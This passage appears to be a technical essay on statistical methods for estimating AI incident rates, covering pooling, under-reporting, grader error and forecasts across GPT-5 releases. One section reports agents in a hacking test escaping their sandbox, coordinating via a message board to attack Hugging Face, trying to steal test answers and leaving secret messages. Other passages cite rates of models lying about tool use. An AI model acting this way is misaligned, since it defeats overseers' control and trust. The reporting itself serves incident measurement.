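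The researchers used the level and trend of each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's κ measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

The news record was therefore almost useless for identifying the phase in the official record. The monthly counts were also weakly correlated, at 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation, so a uniform delay does not explain the mismatch.

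Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. The news series had no incidents in 54% of the shared months, and the researchers assigned all of these to a phase that the official series never entered, so the two series could not agree in those months. The two sources also covered different events, since the AIID included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The paper reports 85 shared months, although its dates span only 74. The result is still a strong reason not to treat news counts as a substitute for official ones, but it does not measure how many collisions journalists missed.

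From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents reported in the news each month was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with an unchanged rate.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading the reports. From their reading, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the start of rival Cruise's deployment in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these events mark changes in the amount of driving. The events therefore help with exposure but are of little use for estimating risk per mile.

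Long delays mainly lower the counts for the latest periods. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 170 days, for example, the record would contain only 8% of a 30-day month's incidents at the end of that month. It would contain 68% six months later and 89% after a year. A chart of the raw counts would show a steep recent fall even if the monthly number of incidents had not changed.

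*Nowcasting* corrects for this by estimating how complete each period's record is. In the gamma-Poisson model, the analyst can multiply exposure by this estimate. For the latest month, that would reduce the companion app's exposure from 0.2 to 0.017 and the weight on its own data from 29% to 3%. The estimated rate would then be almost entirely the group mean, which is appropriate because so little is known about that month.

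### Records that stand for thousands of cases

Mengesha and colleagues show how much a total can depend on a few unusual records. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching records and estimate how many cases each represented. They also examined the OECD monitor and made a separate estimate from usage data.

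| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases those records represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching OECD records | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| OECD cases without duplicates and composite records | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Harmful conversations estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of conversations about self-harm | 60% | 33% | 0.6 times |

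Two composite records caused the large rise in AIID cases. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Neither described an individual event. Under the AIID's October 2026 guide, studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events belong in a separate category called "issues". A change in how editors apply that rule could therefore raise or lower the count by thousands.

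A pooling model would make the problem worse if it treated 10,014 as an ordinary Poisson count. It would calculate a relative error of 1% and barely shrink the estimate, even though the figure comes from a guess about two records. An analyst should exclude composite records from the count, or use them as separate evidence with a much larger error.

The usage-based estimate shows a different trend from the databases. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, faster than the harmful ones, so the estimated risk per conversation fell. But this calculation assumes that OpenAI's figures apply to every major chatbot and that its models fail as often in ordinary conversations as in deliberately difficult tests. The second assumption probably overstates the harmful share. After roughly accounting for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability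 that exposure was rising while risk per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the trends were too uncertain to classify.

### Graders that make mistakes

Reading every conversation would remove the reporting problem, but at that scale the reader has to be an automatic grader. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real incidents it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 10 per 100,000. The grader then flags

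5 × 0.9 + 10 = 14.5 per 100,000

The observed rate is almost three times the true rate, and 69% of flags (10 of every 14.5) are false. The grader correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless conversations, but false flags still outnumber correct ones because there are 20,000 harmless conversations for every real incident. The false flags also make improvement harder to detect. If the developer halved the true rate, the observed rate would fall by only 16%, from 14.5 to 12.25.

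Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here it gives (14.5 − 10)/0.9, which is 5 per 100,000. The result is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the developer assumed a false-positive rate of 8, the corrected rate would be 7.2. At 14 it would be 0.6, and above 14.5 it would be negative, which is impossible.

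Measuring such a small false-positive rate takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, a test on 1,200 harmless conversations with no false alarms would show only that the rate is below 250 per 100,000. To estimate a rate of 10 per 100,000 with a relative error of 10%, the developer would need about 100 false alarms, which would take about a million harmless conversations. Having people check the flagged conversations is usually easier. Five million conversations would produce about 725 flags, and checking them would remove the false ones. The developer would still need a weighted sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many incidents the grader missed.

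Error rates can also vary widely between types of incident. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a collection of real incidents. Both are members of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, but the analysis is not an official OWASP release. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. Their *precision*, the share of labels that were correct, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. It was only 13% for weaknesses in the databases that some AI systems search for relevant text. A ranking by raw counts would therefore partly reflect labeling errors.

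If *recall* is the share of a category's real incidents that the classifier finds, a simple correction is

estimated incidents = labels × precision / recall

Low precision lowers the estimated number of incidents, and low recall raises it. For example, with 100 labels and a recall of 50%, the estimate is 186 incidents if precision is 93% but 26 if precision is 13%. Any upward correction must therefore come from low recall, although Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision receive large upward corrections.

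They used a *measurement-error model*, which treats precision and recall as probability distributions and carries their uncertainty through to the estimated rates. This is safer than using a single correction factor, but it cannot replace missing measurements. All 323 dedicated precision checks came from security databases, and none from the 342 incidents in a database of wider AI harms. For 16 of the 20 categories, the model had no direct measurement of recall among those harms and assumed it was about 1%. At that value, each correctly labelled incident counts as about 100 incidents in the estimate. In the resulting ranking, the plausible positions for most categories span ten or more places. Agreement with the experts was weak (κ = 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57), so the data do not show which ranking is better.

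### Incidents that nobody reports

An under-reporting model treats the recorded count as a random part of the true count. If true incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ and each enters the record with probability π, then

recorded count ~ Poisson(Eλπ)

The data depend only on λπ, the product of the incident rate and the reporting probability. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond Marques da Silva (2019) used outside information to separate the two for tuberculosis in Brazil. They predicted the disease rate from some variables and reporting from another, the promptness of treatment, and based a prior for the average reporting probability on World Health Organization estimates.

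The prior on π matters however much data there is. Suppose a developer records 10 incidents in a million conversations and believes that π is between 25% and 50%. Ignoring random error, the true rate is between 2 and 4 per 100,000. With a hundred times as much traffic, random error would almost vanish, but the range would still be 2 to 4. The developer can narrow this range by planting known incidents in test traffic and counting how many get recorded, provided that the planted incidents resemble real ones.

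Once π has a value, the gamma-Poisson formula needs only a small change:

pooled rate = (a + y) / (b + πE)

If the companion app's log captured half of its incidents, its effective exposure would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, its pooled rate would rise from 7.1 to 8.3. Doubling the old estimate would give 14.2, which is too high because it would also double the part that came from the group mean.

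Drug regulators have long faced the harder case in which neither exposure nor reporting is known. They receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian Data Mining in Large Frequency Tables* (1999) avoids the missing denominator by asking which drug and side effect appear together more often than expected. For AI products, the expected number of reports for one product and one type of incident would be

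expected reports = reports for the product × reports of that type / all reports

Suppose a database has 1,000 reports, of which 50 concern a particular chatbot and 40 concern self-harm. The expected number of reports concerning both is 50 × 40/1,000, or 2. If there are six, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 3. A less common pair might have one report and an expected number of 0.1, which gives a ratio of 10.

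DuMouchel shrinks these ratios with a version of the gamma-Poisson model in which the expected count replaces exposure. With a prior mean of 1 and a = b = 2, the ratio of 3 becomes (6 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 2.0. The ratio of 10 becomes (1 + 2)/(0.1 + 2), or 1.4, so the pair with six reports now ranks higher. DuMouchel's actual prior mixes two gamma distributions, which lets most ratios stay near 1 while the ratios for a few unusual pairs stay high.

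The method cancels some reporting biases. If users of one chatbot report every type of problem twice as often as users of other chatbots, both its observed and expected counts are higher, and its ratios change little. But a lawsuit that prompts reports of self-harm involving one chatbot would raise that chatbot's self-harm ratio without any change in risk. The method also cannot detect a product that is twice as dangerous in every respect, because all its ratios could still be close to 1. It is useful for choosing which reports to investigate first, but it does not estimate an incident rate.

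### Biases that pooling cannot remove

Pooling reduces random error, but these biases are systematic. If every deployment's log missed half of its incidents, the raw rates, the group mean and the pooled rates would all be about half their true values. Adding deployments would narrow the intervals around the wrong values. Comparisons between products would still be roughly right, and so would trends, unless the missing share changed over time, for example because a developer improved its detector.

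Biases that differ between deployments can be harder to notice. Suppose a small product has 20,000 conversations and a true rate of 16 incidents per 100,000, four times the group mean. The grader misses three quarters of its incidents because its users write in slang, so the expected recorded rate is 4, the same as the group mean. If the log shows one incident, the exact 95% interval for the raw rate is 0.1 to 28, which includes the true rate. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the pooled estimate is 4.3 with an interval of 0.9 to 10.3, which excludes the true rate. Pooling makes the product look ordinary, even though its own record is too sparse to show whether it is.

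Suppose two large deployments both have a true rate of 5 incidents per 100,000 conversations, but patients using one of them often discuss overdoses for legitimate reasons. If the grader catches 90% of true incidents and its false-positive rate is 30 per 100,000 for that deployment and 10 for the other, it will flag 34.5 and 14.5 conversations per 100,000. A pooling model will treat this gap as a real difference in safety. The gap will also raise the estimated between-group variance, so the model will shrink every other deployment's estimate less.

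Mercer and colleagues could estimate such differences because several surveys covered the same Tanzanian regions. A developer could create a similar overlap by running two graders on some of the same conversations, or by having one team of reviewers check samples from every product. Neither method would remove errors that all the graders share.

### One attack by 700 agents

Even with a complete and accurate log, someone must decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reports that an August investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to KQED, the attack involved more than 17,000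 automated actions.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Incident reportable under SB 53, according to a state official | 0 |
| Coordinated attack | 1 |
| Participating agent | About 700 |
| Automated action | More than 17,000 |

The count is zero because of the law's threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and later asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The AIID's guide would favour a single record for a coordinated operation with the same actors, tools and aim. Under the guide, editors may add a record for a part of the operation that is useful on its own, but should not create one for every target or action.

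Grouping can also determine whether an event reaches a regulator. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that SB 53 and the EU AI Act assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with the same cause may each fall below the reporting threshold. By contrast, EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

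For a pooled rate, the unit should be an event that occurs roughly independently of the others. Suppose the new agent's single incident had been an attack by 700 copies. Counting the attack once gives a pooled rate of 5.5 per 100,000, while counting it as 700 incidents gives 702/0.55, or about 1,276, with a relative error of only 4%. The error is that small only because the model treats one failure as 700 independent ones. A better approach is to count the attack once, record its size, and estimate the frequency and size of such events separately. To estimate how many people such events harm, the developer can multiply frequency by average size, but the average will be very uncertain when one event dominates it.

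Smaller bursts also matter. Suppose 50 of consumer chat's 200 incidents came from one faulty update and the other 150 were independent. If bursts occur independently of one another, the variance of the total is approximately the sum of the squared burst sizes:

150 × 1² + 50² = 2,650

The variance of 2,650 gives a standard error of about 51 incidents, compared with 14 under the simple Poisson model. The relative error is 26% instead of 7%, so the 200 incidents contain about as much information as 15 independent ones. In the gamma-Poisson model, the analyst can approximate this loss of information by dividing exposure by 2,650/200, or about 13, which lowers the weight on consumer chat's own data from 99% to 88%.

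When analysts cannot identify bursts in a log, they often model the counts with the *negative binomial* distribution. A count with expected value μ then has variance μ + μ²/k, so a smaller k means more overdispersion. With k = 20, the variance is 2,200 for a cell with an expected count of 200, but 1.05 for a cell with an expected count of 1. Using a single k for all cells may therefore understate the effect of bursts in small deployments.

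Negative binomial counts can come from rates that change from month to month or from independent bursts of incidents that occur at a constant rate, so the distribution does not identify the cause of the extra variation. With one count per deployment, a model may treat a burst as a lasting difference between products and shrink its estimates too little. Several periods of data help, as does a log of which incidents share a cause.

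One incident can also cause another. Mission Local reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to steal the answers to their test and left secret messages for each other, so one agent's cheating may have encouraged others.

Suppose a developer runs 100 teams of ten agents, and each team has a 5% chance that one agent starts cheating and the other nine follow. The expected number of cheating agents is 50. If agents acted independently, the standard deviation would be about 7, but because whole teams cheat together, it is about 22. When cheating spreads within teams, the number of agents also becomes a less reliable measure of exposure. Doubling the number of isolated agents should double the number of incidents, but doubling the size of each team could more than double it, so a rate estimated from small teams may not apply to large ones.

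## Which deployments and periods are alike

Once a developer has a usable count for each cell, it must decide which other cells should inform each estimate. Health statisticians could base this choice on location and time. A developer can use time, a record of which model each product runs, and some knowledge of its users.

### The regional model for AI products

The regional model carries over if effects for products, users and model versions take the place of effects for regions. For deployment d in period t, it becomes

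y_dt ~ Poisson(E_dt × rate_dt)

log(rate_dt) = μ + x_dtβ + P + U + M + α_t + ε_t + δ_dt

| Term | Cells that share its value |
|---|---|
| μ, overall level | All cells |
| x_dtβ, covariates | Cells with the same measured features, such as average conversation length |
| P, product | Every cell of one product, whoever uses it and whichever model it runs |
| U, user population | Every cell that serves one population, such as minors |
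| M, model version | Every cell that runs one version |
| α_t and ε_t, trend and shock | All cells in one period |
| δ_dt, interaction | One cell, or similar cells, depending on the type of interaction |

As in the regional model, each group of effects has its own variance. A deployment runs only one model version, so a new release ends one deployment and starts another. The two deployments share product and population effects, so the old deployment's record still informs the estimate for the new one, and the version effect allows for a change between them.

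The model can also estimate a rate for a combination that has no data. Suppose the overall level is 4 per 100,000 and a developer opens consumer chat to teenagers on a new model version. If the multipliers are 0.9 for consumer chat, 1.8 for minors and 1.2 for the new version, the expected rate is 4 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 1.2, or about 7.8 per 100,000. The interval around this estimate should be wide, because teenagers may use consumer chat differently from how adults use it and from how minors use other products.

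An analyst can separate the effect of a new model version from the effect of time only if deployments upgrade at different times. If all six deployments upgrade on 1 March and incident rates rise by 30% that month, the new version and some other change in March could each explain the rise equally well. With a staggered rollout, the deployments still running the old version in March would provide a comparison.

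### What could replace the map

Two products might have similar incident rates because they share a base model, give it the same tools, use similar system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or serve users of the same age. The next table lists invented features for the six deployments.

| Deployment | Base model | Tools | Safety instructions | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
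| A. Consumer chat | Large | Web search | Standard | Adults |
| B. Coding assistant | Large | Runs code | Standard | Adults |
| C. Tutoring | Small | None | Strict | Minors |
| D. Companion app for teenagers | Small | None | Standard | Minors |
| E. Medical pilot | Large | None | Strict | Adults |
| F. New agent | Large | Runs code | Standard | Adults |

The choice of neighbour strongly affects the estimates for the small deployments. Suppose each gets a prior centred on the raw rate of one larger deployment, and the prior still has the same weight as 50,000 conversations.

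| Prior centred on | D. Companion app | E. Medical pilot | F. New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant (2) | 5.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Consumer chat (4) | 7.1 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Tutoring (7) | 9.3 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

The new agent shares all four features with the coding assistant, and the companion app shares three with tutoring. Using those neighbours instead of treating all six deployments as exchangeable would raise the companion app's estimate from 7.1 to 9.3 and lower the new agent's from 5.5 to 3.6, which is below consumer chat.

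A *similarity graph* turns such resemblances into a list of neighbours, which the analyst can use in an ICAR prior as if it were a map. The analyst has to choose how many features two deployments must share to be linked, and cannot determine the right number from six counts. Requiring three shared features puts consumer chat, the coding assistant and the new agent in one group, puts tutoring and the companion app in another, and leaves the medical pilot with no neighbours. The smooth effects then cannot represent differences between these groups. Requiring two makes the medical pilot the only connection between the adult products and the products for minors. Requiring one makes the companion app a neighbour of all five other deployments.

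*Crossed group effects* do not need the threshold. Each deployment belongs to several groups, such as those for its base model, tools and user age, and each group has its own effect. If user age makes no difference, the estimated variance between age groups falls toward zero, and sharing an age group no longer affects how deployments are pooled. A graph with a single variance cannot drop one feature and keep the others.

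However, crossed effects need features that appear in different combinations. In the table, both products for minors use the small model and every adult product uses the large one, so tutoring's high rate could come from its users or from its model. This hardly matters for the companion app, which has both features. For a new adult product on the small model, the expected rate could be close to 7 if the high rate comes from the model, or close to 3 if it comes from the users' age. Running tutoring on the large model for some of its users would help to distinguish the two causes. Lambros and Wilson had a similar problem with three of their 20 risk categories. Nearly all the incidents in each came from one kind of source, so their model could not cross-check the rates against other sources.

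### Evidence on which similarities matter

AI researchers have already fitted crossed effects to test scores. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, analysed seven language models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages, with effects for models, languages, and combinations of model, benchmark and language. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 67% of the variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. On reasoning tests, differences between models accounted for only 13%, while pairings of model and benchmark accounted for 46%.

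A version's incident record in consumer chat would help estimate its rate in tutoring if its faults show up everywhere, as with the understanding tests. It would help much less if the faults depend on the task, as with the reasoning tests. These percentages don't show how large the effects would be for incidents, because they measure accuracy and come from only seven models.

A language's script, family, online resources and distance from English explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tests (90% interval: 57% to 93%) and 92% on reasoning tests (73% to 99%).

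Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested how much pooling itself improves estimates, using data for which they knew the true answers. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. The direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and a Fay-Herriot model that pulled them toward a common average barely reduced it. Pulling each estimate toward a prediction based on how well earlier models had done on that type of task reduced the error to 6.7 points. Also using question-level difficulty and grouping task types by benchmark reduced it to 5.9 points.

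Their second data set contained satisfaction ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, for 21 models in three types of conversation. When the only predictor was an automatic judge's score, grouping the 63 combinations by model cut the error from 2.25 to 1.94 points. When the predictors also described the conversations, for example by response length, grouping raised the error from 1.53 to 1.72. Group effects may therefore be most useful as substitutes for features the analyst has not measured. Both data sets concern averages, have no time term, and contain far more information per group than a rare incident would provide. Still, the results suggest that a developer should record good features before building an elaborate graph.

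Similarity can also be a matter of degree. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of driverless-car insurance, pools crashes by city, software version and period. It compares independent city effects with effects whose correlations depend on how alike the cities are, based on features such as the density of intersections and the share of people who walk to work. Boston and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.87. If that is the correlation between their effects, knowing San Francisco's effect would remove 0.87², or 76%, of the prior variance for Boston's. For Miami, whose similarity to San Francisco is 0.80, it would remove 64%.

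This is the closest published work to the model for AI products. The cell with the most crashes, one software version in Phoenix in one quarter, had only a few dozen. Two searches of preprints found no space-time model of incidents involving language models, although one may exist elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues applied exposure-adjusted time-series models to news reports, and they describe their results as patterns of reporting, not true rates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent".

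### How products differ from regions

Most developers have far fewer products than a country has regions. Mercer and colleagues studied 21 regions in Tanzania, and Dong and Wakefield studied 37 states in Nigeria. A trial of AI help with laboratory work is an example of pooling across five units. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. Only four of the 77 people with AI help and five of the 76 without it completed the core sequence of three tasks.

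Because successes were rare, the researchers also fitted a model that partially pooled the effect of AI help across all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI help would multiply the chance of success on a new task of the same kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling gave a usable summary, but the interval includes 1, so it could not establish whether AI helped. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and their alternative models gave similar pooled effects but different effects for individual tasks. For a developer with six deployments, the overall average should likewise be more robust to the choice of statistical model than the ranking of products.

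Model versions are also short-lived. OpenAI's sampling windows covered about 14 weeks for GPT-5 and about four weeks for GPT-5.1. If the medical pilot has 20,000 conversations a month and a rate of 4 incidents per 100,000 conversations, the expected count over four weeks is less than one. Any estimate of the pilot's rate on a particular version must therefore rely almost entirely on data from earlier versions or other products.

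The way people use a product can change faster than the population of a district. A new tool can bring in users with different problems, and school holidays can change what teenagers ask a chatbot. A deployment's traffic can change even when its name and model stay the same. Covariates for topic or user age can account for changes the developer measures, and the time terms and interaction have to account for the rest.

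Deployments differ most from geographic areas in that a flaw in a shared base model can affect every product on the same day. Suppose all six deployments receive a new version and consumer chat's incidents rise from 200 to 400 with the same traffic. If the analyst attributes the doubling to the version effect, the medical pilot's estimate also doubles, from 2.9 to 5.8, before the pilot has recorded any incidents. The higher estimate would be a useful early warning if the base model caused the increase, but a false alarm if a change to consumer chat's own system prompt caused it.

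The coding assistant could help distinguish a common shock from a local one. If its old rate of 2 per 100,000 doubled, it would have 40 incidents on average, and the chance of 20 or fewer would be less than one in 2,000. Another count of 20 would therefore be strong evidence that the doubling was not shared. The medical pilot could not provide such evidence, because it would have no incidents 45% of the time at a rate of 4 and 20% of the time at a rate of 8. A developer needs at least two large products on the same model to make this distinction.

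### Interactions for deployments

Knorr-Held's four types describe how a product can depart from the trend that the other terms predict. In the table, a departure can continue into the successor deployment when a product changes model version.

| Type | Assumption about departures | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unrelated between products and between periods | Users of one app share a way around its safety rules, and the developer blocks it within a month |
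| II | Lasting, but unrelated between products | One companion app gradually attracts younger users |
| III | Shared by similar products for one period | A content filter used by several products fails for a month |
| IV | Shared by similar products and lasting | People gradually give longer tasks to every product that runs code |

Types I and II need no graph, so they are the easiest to start with. Type II is more useful for a small deployment because it can combine several months of one product's data. The shared version effect already captures one of the main changes that Types III and IV would represent.

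When there are few units, a simpler form of Type IV may be enough. *Modelling Access to Violence Against Women Support Centres in Apulia* (2025) assumes that each year's local departures keep a fraction r of the previous year's and add a new change that nearby places share. This requires only a scale parameter and the correlation r, besides the strength of the spatial association. With r = 0.7, a product that was 20% above its expected level last month would be about 14% above it this month, before adding the new change it shares with similar products.

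### From cells to a product total

A developer may need one rate for a product that serves several populations. The usual method, *post-stratification*, weights each population's pooled rate by its share of the product's use:

product rate = sum of (share of conversations × pooled rate)

If adults account for 95% of a chatbot's conversations with an incident rate of 3 per 100,000, and teenagers account for 5% with a rate of 8 per 100,000, the product's overall rate is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 8, or 3.25 per 100,000. Weighting each group by its share of conversations also corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If half the conversations reviewers read came from teenagers, the unweighted average would be 5.5 per 100,000. Survey researchers often fit a pooling model for the groups first, then weight its estimates to match the population. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adapts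 this method to the ratings that a minority of users give to chatbot answers.

The right weights depend on what the developer wants to know. If the teenagers' share rises from 5% to 20%, the chatbot's rate rises from 3.25 to 4.0, even though it is no more dangerous for either group. The developer should use current shares to predict how many incidents will occur, but the same shares for every period to find out whether the product has become safer. The shares also have to be accurate. If the developer had missed half of the teenagers, and their true share was 10% instead of 5%, the rate would be 3.5, not 3.25.

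The same choice of weights arises when averaging across products. Weighting the pooled rates for the six deployments by conversations gives 3.8, the rate for the average conversation, which mostly reflects the rate for consumer chat. Weighting each deployment equally gives 4.7, the rate for the average product.

The uncertainty of a total depends on whether the errors in its parts are related. Suppose a product has ten equally large cells, each with a relative error of 30%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total has a relative error of 9.5%. If they all come from uncertainty about one version effect, they don't cancel and the total's relative error is also 30%. The analyst can account for this by drawing all the rates together from the posterior and computing the total for each draw.

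### Rates across four GPT-5 releases

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives detailed public figures on how such rates change between releases. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. An automatic grader checked the model's last response in each conversation for each category. The table gives five of the rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response by the model.

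| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Largest change at a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 times |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 1.8 times |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 2.2 times |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 3.3 times |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 18 times |

Self-harm rates changed little, so earlier releases would have predicted the next one well. For hate, predictions from earlier releases would have been off by a factor of two or three each time. Some of the change is chance, but exactly how much can't be calculated, and any counts derived from these figures are approximate, because the study gives sample sizes in conversations and rates in turns. A rate of 0.1 per 100,000 would be only a fifth of a case in GPT-5's 200,000 conversations, so the number of turns must have been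 larger.

Related categories often changed together. Hate, harassment and extremism all rose, fell and rose again, as did sexual content involving minors. Violent wrongdoing fell, rose and fell again, while self-harm fell at every release. A model with one version effect for all incident types could not have fit these differences, so each category, or each group of related categories, needs its own effect. But three changes are weak evidence for any particular grouping, and a single hateful conversation may count toward several categories.

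The study tests borrowing over time but not between products, because this analysis covered only ChatGPT and excluded business customers, coding agents and outside software built on the models. The researchers took conversations with the previous model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these responses as their forecast for the new release. They compared this forecast with the simplest form of borrowing over time, which assumes that the previous release's rate will continue.

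For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered a comparison based on the average probability that each forecast gave to the observed data. Simulation did not beat the previous rate (p = 0.66). This supports borrowing over time because the previous rate was hard to improve on, but it does not prove that the previous rate was the better forecast. Before the researchers corrected errors in the inputs, the same test gave p = 0.20, which was also not significant.

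A few common categories also dominate the average. Simulation's estimate was well below the true rate for fabricated facts, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 turns. Without that category, the average would have favoured simulation, which was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories by the same measure.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where simulation came closer than the previous rate in eight. It came closer in three of the nine categories that changed less. But the previous rate is bound to perform badly in categories selected because their rates changed, and a developer does not know before a release which ones those will be.

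The rates in two categories roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the 198.2 forecast from simulation. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, rose from 11.0 to 35.2. The forecast from simulation was a fall to 1.7, so the actual rate was about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

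Missing a jump in the rate would distort the estimate most for a small product. With 20,000 turns and a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns, the expected count of calculator hacking would be about seven cases. If the prior were centred on the old rate of 11 and weighted as 50,000 turns, the pooled rate would be (5.5 + 7)/0.7, or 17.9, about half the true rate. The missed jump would hardly affect ChatGPT's estimate, because ChatGPT has so much data.

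The study also found that rates changed considerably while the same release was in use. In the median category, the variation within a release was larger than the change between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, the change between releases was larger, so the biggest changes tended to occur at releases. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while a release was in use, which may explain some of the variation within releases. Some may also be due to chance, since a weekly rate is based on fewer cases than the rate for a whole release.

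### Random walks with breaks

These results argue against two simple models. A constant rate for each version would ignore the changes between releases, while a random walk with the same step variance every week would treat a release like any other week. A compromise is a random walk with an extra variance at each release:

step ~ Normal(0, s) in ordinary weeks, and Normal(0, s + r) at a release

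This is an inference from the study's results, and Williams and colleagues did not test it. Averaging the squared changes in the log of the published rates over the three releases gives a rough estimate of r, 0.03 for self-harm and 0.88 for hate. Both figures include chance variation and ordinary drift, so they probably overstate r.

Suppose the companion app's rate was known to be 6 before a release, and its three incidents afterwards gave a raw rate of 15. With a total step variance of 0.03, the weight on the new data is 0.03/(0.03 + 1/3), or about 8%, and the estimated rate is 6.5. With a variance of 0.88, the weight is 73% and the estimate is 11.7. A developer that used one break variance for every type of incident could smooth away a real jump in hate incidents or overreact to noise in self-harm incidents. It could instead give each category its own variance and partially pool the variances,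 because three releases are too few to estimate each one separately.

A break also discards information. If the variance is 0.88, the 95% range for the new rate before any data arrive is about 1 to 38, which is too wide to be much use for a product that will see one incident a month. Breaks therefore work best on the shared version effect, which can be estimated quickly from large products' data, while the small products' own effects continue with ordinary steps. With a log of changes to system prompts and tools, the analyst could also add breaks within a release.

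### Simulation forecasts as covariates

A simulation forecast could shift the estimate before a release instead of only widening its range. One way is to mix the forecast with the previous rate on the log scale:

log(expected rate) = w × log(forecast) + (1 − w) × log(previous rate)

The next table shows typical forecast errors as multiples, calculated from the study's figures for nine categories of disallowed content. An error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the true rate.

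| New release | Previous rate (w = 0) | Simulation (w = 1) | Midpoint (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Simulation was much better for GPT-5.1, and the previous rate was much better for GPT-5.2. The midpoint was never the best of the three, but its error varied the least. This suggests treating the simulation as a covariate and estimating w from past releases. Williams and colleagues did not test this, however, and both simulations were retrospective.

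Mixing does not protect against a forecast that is badly wrong. For calculator hacking, the midpoint would have been 4.3 per 100,000, too low by a factor of 8, whereas the previous rate was too low by a factor of only 3.2. The analyst should therefore give the forecast an error of its own and let early data from the release override it quickly.

Outside analysts could also make such forecasts. The researchers ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as well as on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the OpenAI traffic. Analysts could use the WildChat forecasts as a weaker covariate, but would still need real incident counts to estimate w.

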